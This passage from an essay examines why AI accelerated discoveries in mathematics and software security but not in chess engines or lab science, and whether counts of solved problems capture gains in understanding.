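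The laboratory might still gain if AI helps it choose the best ten of the 15. But testing remains slow, and Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps scientists less with laboratory work than with the rest of their research. Mathematicians can avoid this delay when a computer checks their proofs, which may be one reason AI's effects appeared in mathematics first.

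### Why some fields sped up and others did not

Cunningham and Rush offer several possible reasons for the differences between fields, and the first is money. Anthropic, for instance, offered up to $100 million worth of its Claude Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. But inexpensive searches have also produced many results. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Even if all 4,000 attempts cost that much, the total would be at most $4 million. Many companies could afford to spend that on algorithms, so the price of computing probably did not hold those records back.

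AI may also be better suited to some fields, particularly those where results are easy to check. A working attack proves that a vulnerability exists, and Lean can verify a proof. But nanoGPT records and Stockfish improvements are also easy to check, by timing a training run or playing games, so difficulty of checking can't explain why progress on them didn't speed up.

Another possibility is that experts have already found most of the easy improvements to Stockfish, whereas much of the world's software has rarely been searched for flaws. This explanation works less well for mathematics, where people had been working on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years. AI's advantage there may be that it can combine techniques from many specialties. The mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October result on the zeta function used many ideas that people had toyed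 with but never put together.

A field can also look more automated than it is if people judge it by one easily measured task. In a LessWrong discussion of *Why was cybersecurity automated before AI R&D*, a commenter argued that AI has essentially solved finding exploits but not cybersecurity as a whole.

Companies probably keep some progress in AI algorithms secret. OpenAI reported that improvements made with the help of its GPT-5.6 Sol model let it generate text more than 15% more efficiently, but companies have little reason to publish the details of such gains. Stockfish is unlikely to have hidden progress of this kind, because its developers share their code and have no commercial reason to hold improvements back.

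The remaining explanation is poor data. Errors about when discoveries were made, or who made them, can obscure a real change of slope. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances in the summer of 2026, it said there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. AI therefore deserves only part of the credit for those two results, though the missing citations don't make them wrong.

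### Solved problems and understanding

Some mathematicians object to using solved problems as a measure at all. On September 11, Terence Tao posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying. They fear that companies racing to produce solutions will skip this work.

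If they are right, the meaning of the count changed just when Cunningham and Rush were looking for a change of slope. Suppose a typical solution by people brought ten units of new understanding and a typical solution by AI brings two. Three times as many solutions, all by AI, would then bring less understanding than before. Nobody can measure understanding this way, and the true figure for AI could be higher or lower. A graph that counts all solutions equally therefore can't show whether understanding is growing faster.

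People clearly learned something from OpenAI's October proof of the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication. The proof gave no explicit algorithm, but within weeks *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplied one with a more elementary proof, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, extended the bound to other number systems by a different route. The autumn's Riemann proof is much harder to learn from. The Fields medallist James Maynard was excited by it but noted that nobody yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

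Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In one of the *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. Interpreting AI's proofs may likewise take many people. This is a fair answer to the worry that people will never understand the proofs, but it also implies that they will understand them only after the solutions appear, perhaps years later.

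Counts can also miss discoveries. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication contained, as an intermediate step, a lower bound on the size of the circuits needed to check a list for repeated entries. Researchers had been trying to prove a bound of this kind since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI didn't mention the bound in its announcement, and that two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the paper. A count of papers or listed problems would have recorded only the matrix result.

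Counting how often later work uses each result would come closer to measuring its value, but those uses take years to accumulate, and AI can inflate this count too. For example, four other papers in OpenAI's October release already cite its result on the zeta function.
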